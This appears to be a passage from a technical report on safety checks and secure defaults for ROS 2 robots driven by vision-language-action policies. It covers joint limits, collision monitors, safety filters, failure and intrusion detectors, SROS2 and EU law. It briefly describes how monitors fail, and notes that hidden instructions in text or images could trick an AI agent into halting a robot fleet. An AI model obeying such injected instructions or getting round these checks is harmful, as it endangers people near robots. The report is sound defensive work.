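A limit on the age of camera images has to leave room for normal delays. If the camera, network and policy together take 0.15 seconds and the limit is only slightly longer, a short Wi-Fi delay will make the arm pause. The computers' clocks also have to agree, because if the camera computer's clock is ahead, old images will look newer than they are.

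ROS 2's lifespan setting can drop old messages and its deadline setting can report missing ones, but neither has a limit by default.

A range check rejects values that can't be right, such as a joint target beyond the joint's travel. When a policy sends actions in chunks, the check can cover every action before the first one runs. If two consecutive targets are 20 centimetres and a tenth of a second apart, the arm would have to move at 2 metres a second, so the controller can reject the whole chunk. ROS 2 checks only the type of each field, so developers have to write these checks themselves.

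### One source of commands at a time

Arbitration decides which source controls the robot when several send commands. For wheeled robots, the ROS package twist_mux gives each source its own topic, priority and timeout. It forwards commands only from the highest-priority source that has sent one within its timeout. A person with a higher-priority joystick can therefore override the policy, which regains control once the joystick has sent nothing for longer than its timeout.

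That handover can be dangerous. If the joystick's wireless link fails while someone is steering the robot away from a staircase, control returns to the policy that was driving towards the stairs. A lock that a person has to release prevents this.

The team has to install the package and choose the priorities. It also has to prevent other nodes from publishing directly to the motor controller, for example with SROS2 permissions, because their commands would bypass the arbitration.

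Industrial robots have a related requirement. ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, lists "single-point-of-control" among a robot's safety functions.

### Limits on joints

ros2_control is a framework that connects ROS 2 controllers to motors. According to ros2_control's *joint_limits Namespace Reference*, it can clamp a joint's position, velocity and acceleration to their allowed ranges. If a joint may turn only 1 radian either way, the limiter changes a command of 1.4 radians to 1. With a speed limit of 1 radian a second, a sudden jump of half a radian takes at least half a second.

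Clamping can also hide a mistake. If a program sends 90 degrees in a field meant for radians and the joint's limit is 1 radian, the limiter changes 90 to 1 and the joint moves to the end of its range. The arm stays within its limits but goes to the wrong place. Rejecting the command and stopping would make the error easier to notice.

These limits are fairly new in ROS 2. AndyZe (2022), answering a user's question, wrote that ros2_control's trajectory controller "doesn't enforce joint limits at all right now". MoveIt, a separate motion-planning package, did obey them, but a policy that sends its targets straight to the controller skips MoveIt. According to the ROS changelog, developers built limit enforcement into the framework in April 2025. They corrected its handling of position and velocity a week later, and in July they fixed a crash affecting joints with several interfaces.

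ros2_control's *joint limiting* page explains how to switch the limits on or off for the whole robot, one joint or one type of command. The default may differ between releases, so a team should not assume that the limits are active. When they are, ros2_control prints them as it starts.

Force needs a separate limit, because a position command doesn't determine how hard the arm will push against an obstacle. A controller can cap the motors' torque or stop the arm when a sensor measures too much force. Both methods work even when the camera images are wrong.

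### Collision monitors

Nav2, the main navigation software for ROS 2, includes a program that can stop or slow a robot near obstacles. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* page, the program uses sensor data directly, bypassing the route planner and its map of obstacles. A mistake in either therefore does not affect it.

A forum announcement, *Collision Monitor for Emergency-Stopping*, describes three modes. The monitor can stop the robot when enough measurements fall inside a zone, slow it in a larger zone, or reduce its speed to keep it a set number of seconds from a collision.

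Developers set the zones for their own robot. In the example in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor*, the stop zone reaches 0.4 metres ahead and the slowdown zone reaches 0.6 metres. In the slowdown zone, the robot drives at 30% of its commanded speed. A robot moving at 0.5 metres a second would slow to 0.15 metres a second and take about 1.3 seconds, instead of 0.4, to cover the 0.2 metres between the two boundaries.

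The example requires at least four measurements in a zone before the monitor reacts. This prevents a stray reading from stopping the robot, but a thin table leg might produce too few measurements to trigger it.

The Nav2 documentation compares the monitor to a safety-certified laser scanner but warns that the monitor runs on an ordinary processor and has no hard real-time safety certification. If the computer freezes, the monitor stops working.

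### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the proposed action as little as possible while keeping the robot in a defined safe set. If the policy proposes the action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖², subject to the robot staying in the safe set.

The safe set might be every arm position at least 5 centimetres from a wall. If the policy's action keeps the arm in this set, the filter doesn't change the action.

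A common method uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. In other words, h may shrink quickly when the robot is far from the edge, but only slowly when it is close.

Suppose h is the arm's distance from the edge of the safe set and the arm is moving straight towards it at speed u. Then dh/dt = −u, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second and a policy that always proposes 0.25 metres a second, the filter does the following:

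| Distance to the edge | Highest permitted speed | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The arm can always move away from the edge, since that increases h.

The filter's mathematical guarantee holds only if the measurements are correct and the motors respond as the model predicts. If the arm is 10 centimetres from the edge but a faulty sensor reports 30, the filter will allow speeds up to 0.3 metres a second and leave the policy's command of 0.25 unchanged. The arm will cross the edge 0.4 seconds later unless a new measurement corrects the error.

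The safe set also has to account for braking. A mobile robot that travels at 1 metre a second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs

1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1 metre

to stop, so it is already unsafe half a metre from a wall. Computing time matters as well. Li and colleagues warn that a safety measure can make the right decision too late if it adds delay.

The ROS 2 packages described above clamp commands or slow the robot near obstacles, but they do not solve this optimisation problem. A team has to define the safe set for its own robot and add a filter.

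### Stop circuits outside ROS

The last check should work even if the computer running the policy has crashed or an intruder controls it. On an industrial robot, a person can press an emergency stop button, and a safeguard such as a light curtain can trigger a protective stop when someone breaks its beam. A separate safety controller receives these signals and stops the motors without waiting for a ROS message.

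Engineers rate such circuits by how rarely they fail dangerously. On one common scale, Performance Level (PL) d means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and PL b means less than one per 100,000 hours. An ordinary computer running ROS 2 and a VLA has no such rating.

A separate safety circuit still needs protection. On MiR's robots, a default password on the safety controller could let an intruder disable the emergency stop, according to a CISA advisory. Cutting the power can also create a hazard if an arm drops its load, so the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires robots to hold a safe position after a power failure.

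### What ISO 10218 requires

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot and mainly concerns manufacturers. Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the safeguards around them. Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required "just a few safety functions" and that the 2025 edition requires more than 20. She works for a robot manufacturer, Universal Robots, and has chaired ISO's working group on robot safety.

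Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the two editions. New functions include monitoring a robot that should be standing still, and limiting its stopping time and distance. The required reliability now depends on the robot's class:

| Class | Robots it covers | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|
| I | Moving parts up to 10 kg, force up to 50 newtons and speed up to 250 mm/s | PL b or SIL 1 |
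| II | Robots that exceed any of these limits | PL d or SIL 2 |

SIL, or Safety Integrity Level, is another scale for the same kind of reliability.

The 2011 edition had no cybersecurity requirements. The new one requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats. If they find a threat that could create a safety risk, they have to secure the robot's communication interfaces, authenticate users and use encryption. The standard therefore doesn't require encryption on every robot, and a manufacturer could conclude from its assessment that a closed network is enough protection.

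Another new clause requires measures against corrupted, delayed or disguised messages. It is in the part on safety functions, so it would apply to a signal that triggers a protective stop but probably not to the camera images that a policy receives. The table of contents lists no clause on learned controllers.

Part 1 of the ISO standard excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not apply to a robot vacuum. A laboratory counts as an industrial environment if the public has no access, so an industrial arm in a research laboratory could be covered. Robots built before the new edition came out are exempt. In Europe, national standards that conflict with the new edition must be withdrawn by March 2027, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025).

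### A slow but wrong action

Speed and force limits reduce the harm from a collision, but they don't ensure that the robot does the right thing. An arm that stays below 250 millimetres a second and 50 newtons can still pour hot coffee on someone's hand or put the wrong medicine in a tray. The cube-pushing arm could push its cube off the table at 50 millimetres a second without any command breaking a limit.

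In the frozen-camera tests by Suh and colleagues, a force limit could have prevented much of the hard pressing, but not the many cases in which the arm moved the wrong object.

Safety also depends on the tool and the task. A gentle movement that is harmless with a sponge is dangerous with a knife. ISO 10218 therefore no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", and ISO explains that only a complete application can be developed and validated as collaborative. Part 2 of the standard, on application design, covers the hazards of particular tasks, such as cutting or welding, which Part 1 does not.

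### Detecting when a policy is about to fail

A failure detector monitors a running policy and raises an alarm when an attempt seems to be failing. In principle, it could catch a slow but wrong action that stays within every limit.

*SAFE* (2025) introduced a detector that reads a VLA's internal features, the numbers inside the network just before it produces an action. A small second network converts them into a failure score in less than a millisecond. *SAFE* sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from earlier successful attempts to limit false alarms. That limit is guaranteed only if new attempts resemble the earlier ones.

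In simulation, the two versions of the detector had an average ROC-AUC of about 82% on familiar tasks and 77 to 78% on new ones. ROC-AUC is the chance that a failed attempt gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing would give 50%. The measure uses the highest score in each attempt, so alarms that come after the damage still count. The team also tested 13 tasks on a real Franka arm, but did not test whether a detector trained on one robot works on another.

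*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested this detector under changed conditions, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. On a real arm running π0, the detector had an F1 score of 0.41. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The paper's own version, trained and calibrated on deliberately varied attempts, scored 0.54.

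A detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, even though the robot would never finish a task with it. The score is that high because more than half of the attempts failed and F1 doesn't count successes where the detector correctly raises no alarm. The two real scores are averages over nine alarm settings, so the best setting may have scored higher. With a second policy, π0-FAST, the new version scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

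*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts only alarms raised before or at the moment of failure. The researchers collected 3,180 attempts by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, used another AI model to label the failure times, and trained a detector, VLA-TuG, on the period before each failure. Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random guessing would score about 20%.

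| Test | SAFE (%) | VLA-TuG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot, familiar tasks | 44.5 | 47.6 |
| Real robot, new tasks | 25.1 | 25.8 |
| Simulation, familiar skills | 62.5 | 67.8 |
| Simulation, new skills | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Both detectors were therefore only slightly better than guessing on new tasks with a real robot. This result is uncertain because there were only eight real tasks, but it is a poor basis for relying on a detector to prevent accidents.

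VLA-TuG is more useful for showing when its own alarms are unreliable. The paper sets targets for both false alarms and missed failures in 14 simulated test runs. In 4 to 7 of those runs, depending on the target, the method set no threshold because the detector couldn't meet the target. In the remaining runs, it met the false-alarm target on new tasks 40 to 86% of the time, while older methods met it at most 21% of the time.

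False alarms matter more as a policy improves. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of attempts, and its detector catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. In 1,000 attempts, the detector raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30% of its alarms are correct. Operators who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them.

*FailureSpot* (2026) trained its detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others. Podolinsky and colleagues found that it caught fewer failures in time than VLA-TuG in every simulated setting, though VLA-TuG is their own method. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two signals exceeds its threshold. On six real-world tasks, the combination worked more consistently than either signal alone, but combining signals this way can also add false alarms. If each signal wrongly flagged 5% of successes and their errors were independent,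 together they would flag almost 10%.

### Intrusion detection for ROS 2

An intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack in the robot's computers and network traffic. *Securing Swarms* (Boone and Afghah, 2025) tested one on ROSPaCe, a dataset of about 30 million samples recorded over four days. The dataset combines data from ROS 2, the operating system and the network, and includes attacks that send floods of messages or crash nodes. A detector that monitored only network traffic could miss the crashed nodes.

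Labelling attacks in such data takes a lot of work, so the researchers trained their detector on labelled network traffic from a water-tank system and adapted it to the robot data without using labels. The detector was 99% accurate on the water-tank data and 88% on the robot data, where it caught 95% of the attack samples.

The paper does not give a false-alarm rate for the robot data, but its other figures imply that the detector flagged roughly a third of normal samples. Overall accuracy still looks good because most of the samples came from attacks. One simpler method in the comparison reached 95%, apparently by labelling everything as an attack. On a robot that is almost never under attack, nearly all of the detector's alarms would be false.

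Boone and Afghah also cite an earlier study of simulated flooding attacks on ROS 2. A detector trained on labelled attacks was 97% accurate, compared with 64% for one trained without labels. However, labelled examples don't exist for new kinds of attack.

Intrusion detectors trained on one type of robot may not work as well on another. Sabouri found no intrusion dataset for four-legged robots and warns that existing detectors may miss attacks on them or raise more false alarms. A robot that climbs stairs, or slips and recovers, produces patterns that are not in the training data of a detector trained on other machines.

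### When a check uses the policy's own data

A check that reads the same topics as the policy can be misled by the same false data. If a camera's feed freezes on an empty table, a safety filter that uses its images will permit a movement towards someone's hand. A failure detector that reads the policy's internal features also depends on those images. SAFE, SAFECAST and VLA-TuG were tested on new tasks and changed scenes, not on frozen or falsified images.

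Shen and colleagues found the same weakness in checks that used only the arm's own reported data. Some detectors instead look for physical inconsistencies within one sensor's data. Sabouri lists one such detector, Shadow-Catcher, which caught 91.2% of fake laser-scanner readings but also rejected 17.5% of genuine ones.

| Check | Source of its data | Independent of the policy's cameras? | Available in ROS 2? |
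|---|---|---|---|
| Message age | Timestamps | No | Yes, but without a limit by default |
| Message range | Values in the message | No | Developers write it |
| Arbitration | Commands | Yes, but it doesn't check whether a command is sensible | twist_mux, after setup |
| Joint limits | Commands and joint sensors | Yes | ros2_control; check the start-up message |
| Collision monitor | Laser scanner or other sensors | Only with a separate sensor | Nav2, with zones set by the developer |
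| Safety filter | Estimated positions of the robot and obstacles | Only with a separate sensor | Developers add it |
| Failure detector | The policy's internal features | No | Research software |
| Intrusion detector | Network, operating system and ROS activity | Yes, but it can miss a faulty camera | Research software |
| Safety-rated stop | Buttons, light curtains or safety scanners | Yes | No, it uses separate hardware |

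A separate sensor isn't enough if its data takes the same route as the camera's. Nav2's collision monitor may use a laser scanner that the policy ignores, but the monitor receives the scans through a ROS topic. With SROS2 off, another program on the network could publish false scans to that topic. A safety scanner wired directly to the safety controller avoids this problem, but it can detect only that something has entered its zone, not that the arm has picked up the wrong bottle.

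## What should "secure by default" mean for these robots?

A robot is secure by default if it arrives protected and a user has to act to weaken the protection. That definition doesn't specify which protections the robot needs. Some people mean a closed network and others mean encryption, but a robot with both can still push a cube off the table if its camera freezes.

From 11 December 2027, EU law will require companies to sell many connected products, including robots, with a secure default configuration. ROS itself does not have to change, and there is no public sign that its developers have decided to turn SROS2 on by default.

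### Four meanings of the phrase

In the narrowest sense, "secure by default" means that a robot's programs communicate only within one machine until a user allows network access. Another meaning is that every connection uses authentication and encryption. A stricter version adds permissions, so that an authenticated program can use a topic only if somebody has allowed it to. The broadest meaning also requires the robot to move safely even when a trusted program sends it wrong data.

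The table shows whether each default would have prevented failures that researchers have documented.

| Documented failure | One machine only | Authentication and encryption | Permissions as well | Safe with wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' ROS 2 systems interfere by accident | Yes | Yes, with separate keys | Yes, with separate keys | No |
| MiR robots give anyone on their internal networks access to ROS | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
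| A GR00T server answers a stranger's computer | Until the owner opens the network | Yes | Yes | No |
| A malformed discovery message crashes Fast DDS | If it comes from another machine | No | No | Partly |
| A delivery robot publishes false positions after losing its permission | No | No | No | Partly |
| A steering controller treats a position as a velocity | No | No | No | Partly |
| An arm with a frozen camera presses hard on something | No | No | No | Partly |

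Restricting a robot's communication to one machine has very little downside. It might have kept some of the robots found in Brown University's scans off the internet, though not the one that Tellex's group had deliberately put online for a demonstration.

This protection lasts only until the robot needs a second computer. People connect to MiR's robots over the robots' own Wi-Fi, so the manufacturer would have had to open the network before delivery. A team that runs its policy on a separate graphics machine has to open the network on the first day. It therefore matters whether opening the network also turns on authentication, and with Zenoh's current defaults it does not.

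Authentication would also have stopped strangers from reaching the flaw in LeRobot's policy server, but not an attacker who had taken over a legitimate client. Authentication works only if each robot has its own keys. Every Unitree G1 had the same encryption keys, so anyone who extracted them from one robot could have tried them on any other.

Permissions matter once an intruder has valid credentials. Strands Labs' *Security considerations* is the security guide to an Amazon Web Services toolkit that lets AI agents control robots. It warns that one stolen certificate gives full control of every robot in a fleet if the fleet's internet router checks certificates but has no rules about topics. Permissions did not help with the delivery robot that Deng and colleagues tested, because it kept using a right that its owner had withdrawn.

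Only the broadest meaning of "secure by default" covers wrong data from a legitimate source, and it offers only partial protection. Obstacle avoidance stopped a real robot that had received a false position, and a force limit could have prevented much of the hard pressing, but neither would have made the robot complete its task. Motion limits also don't protect privacy, since a robot that moves safely can still send its camera images to a stranger.

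### How much SROS2 slows a robot down

The usual objection to turning on SROS2 for everyone is that encryption takes time. Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, sent messages of 16 to 12,000 bytes between two computers, first over a cable and then over Wi-Fi. SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some of the cable tests and cut throughput by almost half. The delay also grew with message size under SROS2, whereas message size hardly affected it without encryption.

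These results are now mainly of historical interest. The team used one of the first ROS 2 releases, whose DDS security they described as "still not mature". Both computers ran ROS 2 in virtual machines, and one had a slow processor.

*Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023) reports a much smaller overhead in a later test. Security raised the average delay by 7%, from 72.11 to 77.35 milliseconds, and lowered throughput by 1%, while processor use hardly changed. But the test sent only about ten one-kilobyte messages a second, far less data than a single camera can produce, so it would probably not have revealed a limit on throughput.

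Mayoral-Vilches measured average delays over a million messages with DDS Security, with a virtual private network (VPN), and with both together. He warns that using both puts the greatest load on the computer and may add the most delay.

Whether a robot can tolerate the delay depends on how often it needs new commands. A policy that sends ten actions a second leaves 100 milliseconds between them, so 5 extra milliseconds matter little. Sabouri points out that four-legged robots use control topics with 100 to 1,000 messages a second, and that reliable delivery increases the cost of security for each message. Suppose, for illustration, that a message on the fastest of these topics normally takes 0.4 milliseconds and that security increases this by half. The message then takes

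0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 milliseconds,

and the extra 0.2 milliseconds use up a fifth of the one-millisecond cycle.

Designers can often avoid this problem by keeping the fastest control loop on one computer and protecting only the traffic that leaves it. *AXON* (2026), a proposed replacement for DDS in ROS 2, for example, uses shared memory for messages between programs on the same machine and always sends messages to other machines over a protected connection.

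Another option is to give topics different levels of protection. A motor command needs to be genuine but is rarely secret, so a team could sign it without encrypting it. The DDS security standard allows this, but in November 2020 the ROS 2 Security Working Group described SROS2 as "all or nothing" and planned to try different levels of protection with the motion-planning package MoveIt. Two years later, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues still listed as a limitation of SROS2 that encryption and authentication were difficult to configure separately. An administrator can edit the governance file by hand, but that takes more expertise than running a tool.

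Kim and colleagues found that a VPN alone slowed messages less than SROS2 did. But a VPN authenticates computers rather than individual nodes, so a compromised camera driver on an authorised computer could still publish arm commands. The VPN in their tests also depended on a central server.

The delay that security adds is a weak reason to leave it off when a policy sends a few commands a second, but a better one when a slow processor has to update the joints hundreds of times a second.

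### Certificates and changing sets of nodes

Keeping credentials up to date is probably a bigger obstacle than speed. Sabouri reports that teams often leave security out entirely because configuration and certificate management are difficult. A laboratory with three robots and ten enclaves on each has 30 certificates. If each lasts a year and they expire on different dates, somebody has to renew one about every 12 days. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that SROS2 needs better ways to update certificates and keys without interrupting the robot for long.

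ROS also lets developers add and remove nodes at any time, while SROS2 relies on an administrator to decide in advance what each enclave may do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider most ROS 2 systems largely static while they run, but note that robots in a fleet come and go and that some node names include a number that changes. As a compromise, they suggest wildcards, which allow any name that fits a pattern.

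Wildcards can undo some of the protection. Suppose each robot in a fleet reports its position on a topic that includes its number, and the administrator uses a wildcard to let every robot publish on all such topics. New robots can then join without new rules, but robot 3 can also publish a false position for robot 4.

Changing how a program runs can also affect its permissions. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can load several nodes into one process, where the nodes share a single network connection. They therefore also share an enclave, so moving the camera driver into the policy's process to save time would give the driver the policy's permissions.

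Suddenly changing the default would also make new systems incompatible with old ones, because protected and unprotected participants do not communicate. A robot with a newly installed, secured release could not communicate with an older laptop until someone gave the laptop credentials. This problem is worse for *AXON*, which does not communicate with DDS software at all.

Turning security off is the quickest way around any of these problems for a researcher who just wants to try a new camera. If every tutorial explained how to do that on its first page, a secure default would protect few research robots.

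### Making the secure option easy

Better tools are one answer to these objections. The SROS2 tools already create the keys and security files, as Canonical's *Robotics security* explains, so a developer does not have to write certificates by hand.

Getting the permissions right still takes several attempts. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues secured a simulated TurtleBot3 with the Nav2 navigation software, the tool recorded which topics the nodes were using at one moment, so it could easily miss a request that lasted a fraction of a second. Developers therefore have to restart the robot with the draft permissions, read the log of refused requests, correct the rules and try again.

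The same paper describes a useful intermediate step, in which a team issues temporary keys and leaves only access control off while it drafts the permissions. Strangers on the network still cannot join, but the team's own nodes can use any topic. This would be a reasonable default for development, and a beginner would find it much easier to set up than a complete set of permissions.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that poor usability is one reason so few robots are protected. They cite a survey in which 73% of respondents thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26% said they had actually invested. The survey does not show that easier tools would close this gap, and the paper demonstrates the tools on one robot without testing how quickly other developers learn them. The working group's 2020 notes suggest that documentation was also a problem, since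 SROS2 users were not using the existing online resources.

Separate profiles for development and production are another answer. Strands Labs lets its example programs run without authentication so that they work immediately. Outside the development profile, devices must authenticate each other by default. A user who sets authentication to "none" must also set an option acknowledging the danger, and the software then logs an error every time a session opens.

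Strands handles mistakes better than ROS 2 does. In ROS 2, a process with missing security files starts unprotected by default, whereas Strands rejects an incomplete request to turn protection off. But Strands also has a developer preset that supplies both required options, so a single setting can still turn protection off. Its production profile also has a permissive default, which lets any device with a valid certificate use any topic until the owner supplies a list of rules. The software warns about this at every session, though another setting hides the warning.

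The robot also needs a clear point at which to switch profiles, and the natural one is when a user first connects a second machine. The robot could run without certificates while everything stays on one computer, then create its own keys and require the new machine to pair with it, as a phone pairs with a headset. Nobody appears to have tested this design with ROS users.

### When a security check stops the robot

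Security can conflict with safety. Suppose the cube-pushing arm is moving towards somebody's hand and a colleague sends a stop command from a laptop with an expired certificate. If the motor controller rejects every unauthenticated message, it will reject the stop command too.

Accepting stop commands from anyone would solve that problem, but it would also let a stranger on the network halt the robot at any time. Stopping can be dangerous, since a delivery robot could block a fire exit and a drone that cuts its motors will fall.

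| How a person stops the robot | If credentials fail | What a stranger on the network could do |
|---|---|---|
| A button wired to a safety controller | The button still works | Nothing, if the safety controller is off the network |
| An authenticated stop message | The controller rejects the stop | Block the message |
| A stop message that needs no authentication | The message still works | Halt the robot repeatedly |
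| Permission to move that the operator keeps renewing | The robot stops | Halt the robot by blocking the renewals |

The wired button is the safest choice when a person is near the robot. It does not help an operator in another building, who has to rely on a message.

For remote operators, continuous permission is safer than an authenticated stop message alone. The operator's computer sends an authenticated "continue" message ten times a second, and the robot stops if it misses three in a row. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres a second, it travels about

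0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 metres

before it begins to brake. An expired certificate then stops the robot instead of preventing a stop. The disadvantage is that a brief Wi-Fi failure also stops it, so this approach suits an arm on a table better than a robot crossing a busy road.

When an AI agent controls robots, Strands Labs' toolkit requires a person to approve the agent's physical commands by default. This includes emergency stops, because hidden instructions in text or an image could trick the agent into halting a whole fleet. The toolkit also limits agents to three emergency stops a minute, not counting refused requests.

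Requiring an operator to approve each stop makes sense for preventing nuisance stops but is too slow for an emergency. If the operator takes five seconds to respond, a robot driving at half a metre a second travels 2.5 metres. Strands Labs tells owners to maintain a physical emergency stop and keep people away while the robot runs on its own.

An expired certificate could also interrupt a task. Software that enforces expiry while it runs may cut off a node in the middle of a movement. In ROS 2 systems that check credentials only when a node joins, an expired certificate has no effect until the node tries to rejoin. If a camera driver's certificate expires at noon, the driver keeps working, but if it crashes at three and restarts, the other nodes reject it and the policy receives no more images.

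Refusing to start is usually safe because the robot is not yet moving. A robot already in motion needs a planned response, such as finishing the current movement, putting down its load and then stopping. The robot could also warn its owner weeks before a certificate expires and refuse any task that might not finish before then. If a delivery takes 40 minutes and the certificate has 30 minutes left, the robot should not start the delivery.

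A wrong clock can cause the same problem. Certificates have a start date, so a robot whose clock has reset to an earlier year may reject valid certificates. The robot should still be able to stop when this happens.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. From 11 December 2027, these products must have a "secure by default configuration", and users must be able to reset them to their original state. A company that breaks the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

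The Act does not list specific default settings for robots. It requires a level of security that suits the product's risks, based on the manufacturer's own assessment. Other requirements in the same annex come close to several of the meanings above:

| Requirement in the Act | Likely consequence for a ROS 2 robot |
|---|---|
| Limit the ways in from outside | Close discovery and web bridges that customers do not need |
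| Control access, for example by authentication | Turn on SROS2 or an equivalent |
| Protect commands and settings from unauthorised changes | Sign or encrypt motor commands |
| Keep essential functions available during an attack | Make sure the robot can still stop safely |
| Record relevant internal activity | Add a security log, which SROS2 lacks |
| Sell products without known exploitable flaws | Check the DDS version before delivery |

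None of these requires the robot to check whether data from an authorised sensor is true. A robot could therefore meet them and still react badly to a frozen camera.

A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different defaults for a tailor-made product. This exception partly answers the objection from research, because a laboratory could order a custom robot with open defaults. The exception would not cover a standard catalogue model. The requirement would also not apply to a robot that a laboratory builds only for its own use, because that robot is not placed on the market.

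Robots on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Act unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. The Act's reporting duties still apply to them. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting and its *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A company that learns of attacks on a robot it sold years ago therefore has to report them.

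The detailed technical standards are still being written. Manufacturers that follow them will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports a draft that would give the standards' writers two more months. Because the draft amends the request for standards, the dates in the Act would stay the same, and manufacturers would have less time to work with the finished standards.

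### Open-source software and policy servers under the Act

The European Union exempts developers of free and open-source software from a manufacturer's duties if they do not monetise it, even if companies use it in their products. ROS 2's developers therefore do not have to turn SROS2 on by default. A company that sells a robot built with ROS 2 is responsible for the complete product, so it has to change the settings itself.

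The Act also sets lighter obligations for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that support software intended for commercial use. The organisation behind ROS could well be one. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. The Act exempts them from fines.

LeRobot is harder to classify. Hugging Face gives the software away, but under the Act's introduction, free software still counts as commercial if the supplier uses it as a platform to earn money from other services. Whether LeRobot fits that description would depend on how Hugging Face uses it.

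Some policy servers will count as part of the robot. The Act covers remote processing if the robot's manufacturer is responsible for the software and the robot could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A server that runs the manufacturer's VLA on images from a household robot would meet this test. If a university buys an arm and runs π0 on its own GPU server, the manufacturer's duties would not cover that server.

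### Machinery law and American guidance

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, deals with physical danger. As corrected in 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027, almost eleven months before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and the manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental and deliberate corruption. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

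The Machinery Regulation is closer to the broadest meaning of secure by default, because it starts from what the machine might do to people. A robot arm may have to comply with both laws. If an intruder could use an open ROS topic to swing the arm into a worker, the manufacturer would have a problem under that regulation even if no personal data were at risk.

In the United States, CISA's Secure by Design guidance is voluntary. The agency first published it with partners in April 2023 and revised it that October. Under it, manufacturers should deliver products with protections already on, at no extra charge. It also suggests replacing "hardening guides", which tell customers how to secure a product, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of relaxing each setting. The ROS 2 security tutorials are hardening guides because they start with protection switched off.

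CISA's voluntary pledge of May 2024 covers business software and leaves out physical products, so it does not directly address robot manufacturers.

### What ROS's developers have decided

The ROS 2 Security Working Group describes its goal as "striving for a secure-by-default design" that users can adapt to their needs. The latest minutes in a June 2025 copy of its public repository are from November 2023. The group had moved its minutes to another site in 2020, so it may have kept meeting without recording the meetings in the repository.

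The clearest official step in this direction came in 2025, when the ROS 2 project gave Zenoh its highest level of support, as Lee and colleagues report. Users can now choose fully supported middleware that keeps communication on one machine by default. However, Fast DDS remains the default middleware, and the Lyrical release of May 2026 still leaves security off and allows discovery across the whole subnet by default.

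The proposals of 2026 have come mostly from individual users. In the security section of Open Robotics' forum, a September thread on whether robots should need separate authorisation to run software that is already installed got seven replies. In July, a user announced a program that monitors RTPS traffic from outside the robot's own software, and nobody replied. Both are ideas for discussion, not project decisions.

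ROS's developers plan to support Lyrical until May 2031, more than three years after the Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. Unless they tighten its defaults in an update, every company that sells a Lyrical robot in the EU will have to tighten them itself.

### Suggested defaults

No single product or proposal covers all of the middleware, the policy server and the robot's movement, so the table combines defaults from several. "Existing practice" means that at least one product or official example already works this way. "Published proposal" means that somebody has described or built the approach, but it is not in general use. "Inference" means that the default follows from the failures described above, but nobody is known to have proposed it for ROS robots.

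| Part | Default | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Middleware | Nodes communicate within one machine until a user opens the network | Existing practice in Zenoh for ROS 2 |
| Middleware | Connections to other machines always use authentication and encryption | Published proposal: *AXON* |
| Middleware | Each robot creates its own keys when a user first connects another machine | Inference |
| Middleware | Developers use temporary keys while they draft permissions | Published proposal: Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues |
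| Middleware | A process with missing or invalid security files does not start | Inference; ROS 2 offers this as an option |
| Middleware | Turning protection off causes a warning at every session | Existing practice: Strands Labs |
| Policy server | The server accepts connections only from its own machine | Existing practice in LeRobot's examples |
| Policy server | Clients on other machines have to authenticate | Published proposal: Prasetya, with a separate program |
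| Policy server | The server accepts plain data and never loads Python objects from a client | Existing practice: GR00T's msgpack format |
| Policy server | A model cannot run its own downloaded code unless the owner allows it | Existing practice: Strands Labs |
| Motion limits | Joint limits are on, and the robot reports any command that exceeds them | Inference; ros2_control can enforce the limits |
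| Motion limits | The controller discards old commands and stops if new ones do not arrive | Inference; ROS 2 has the settings, but without limits |
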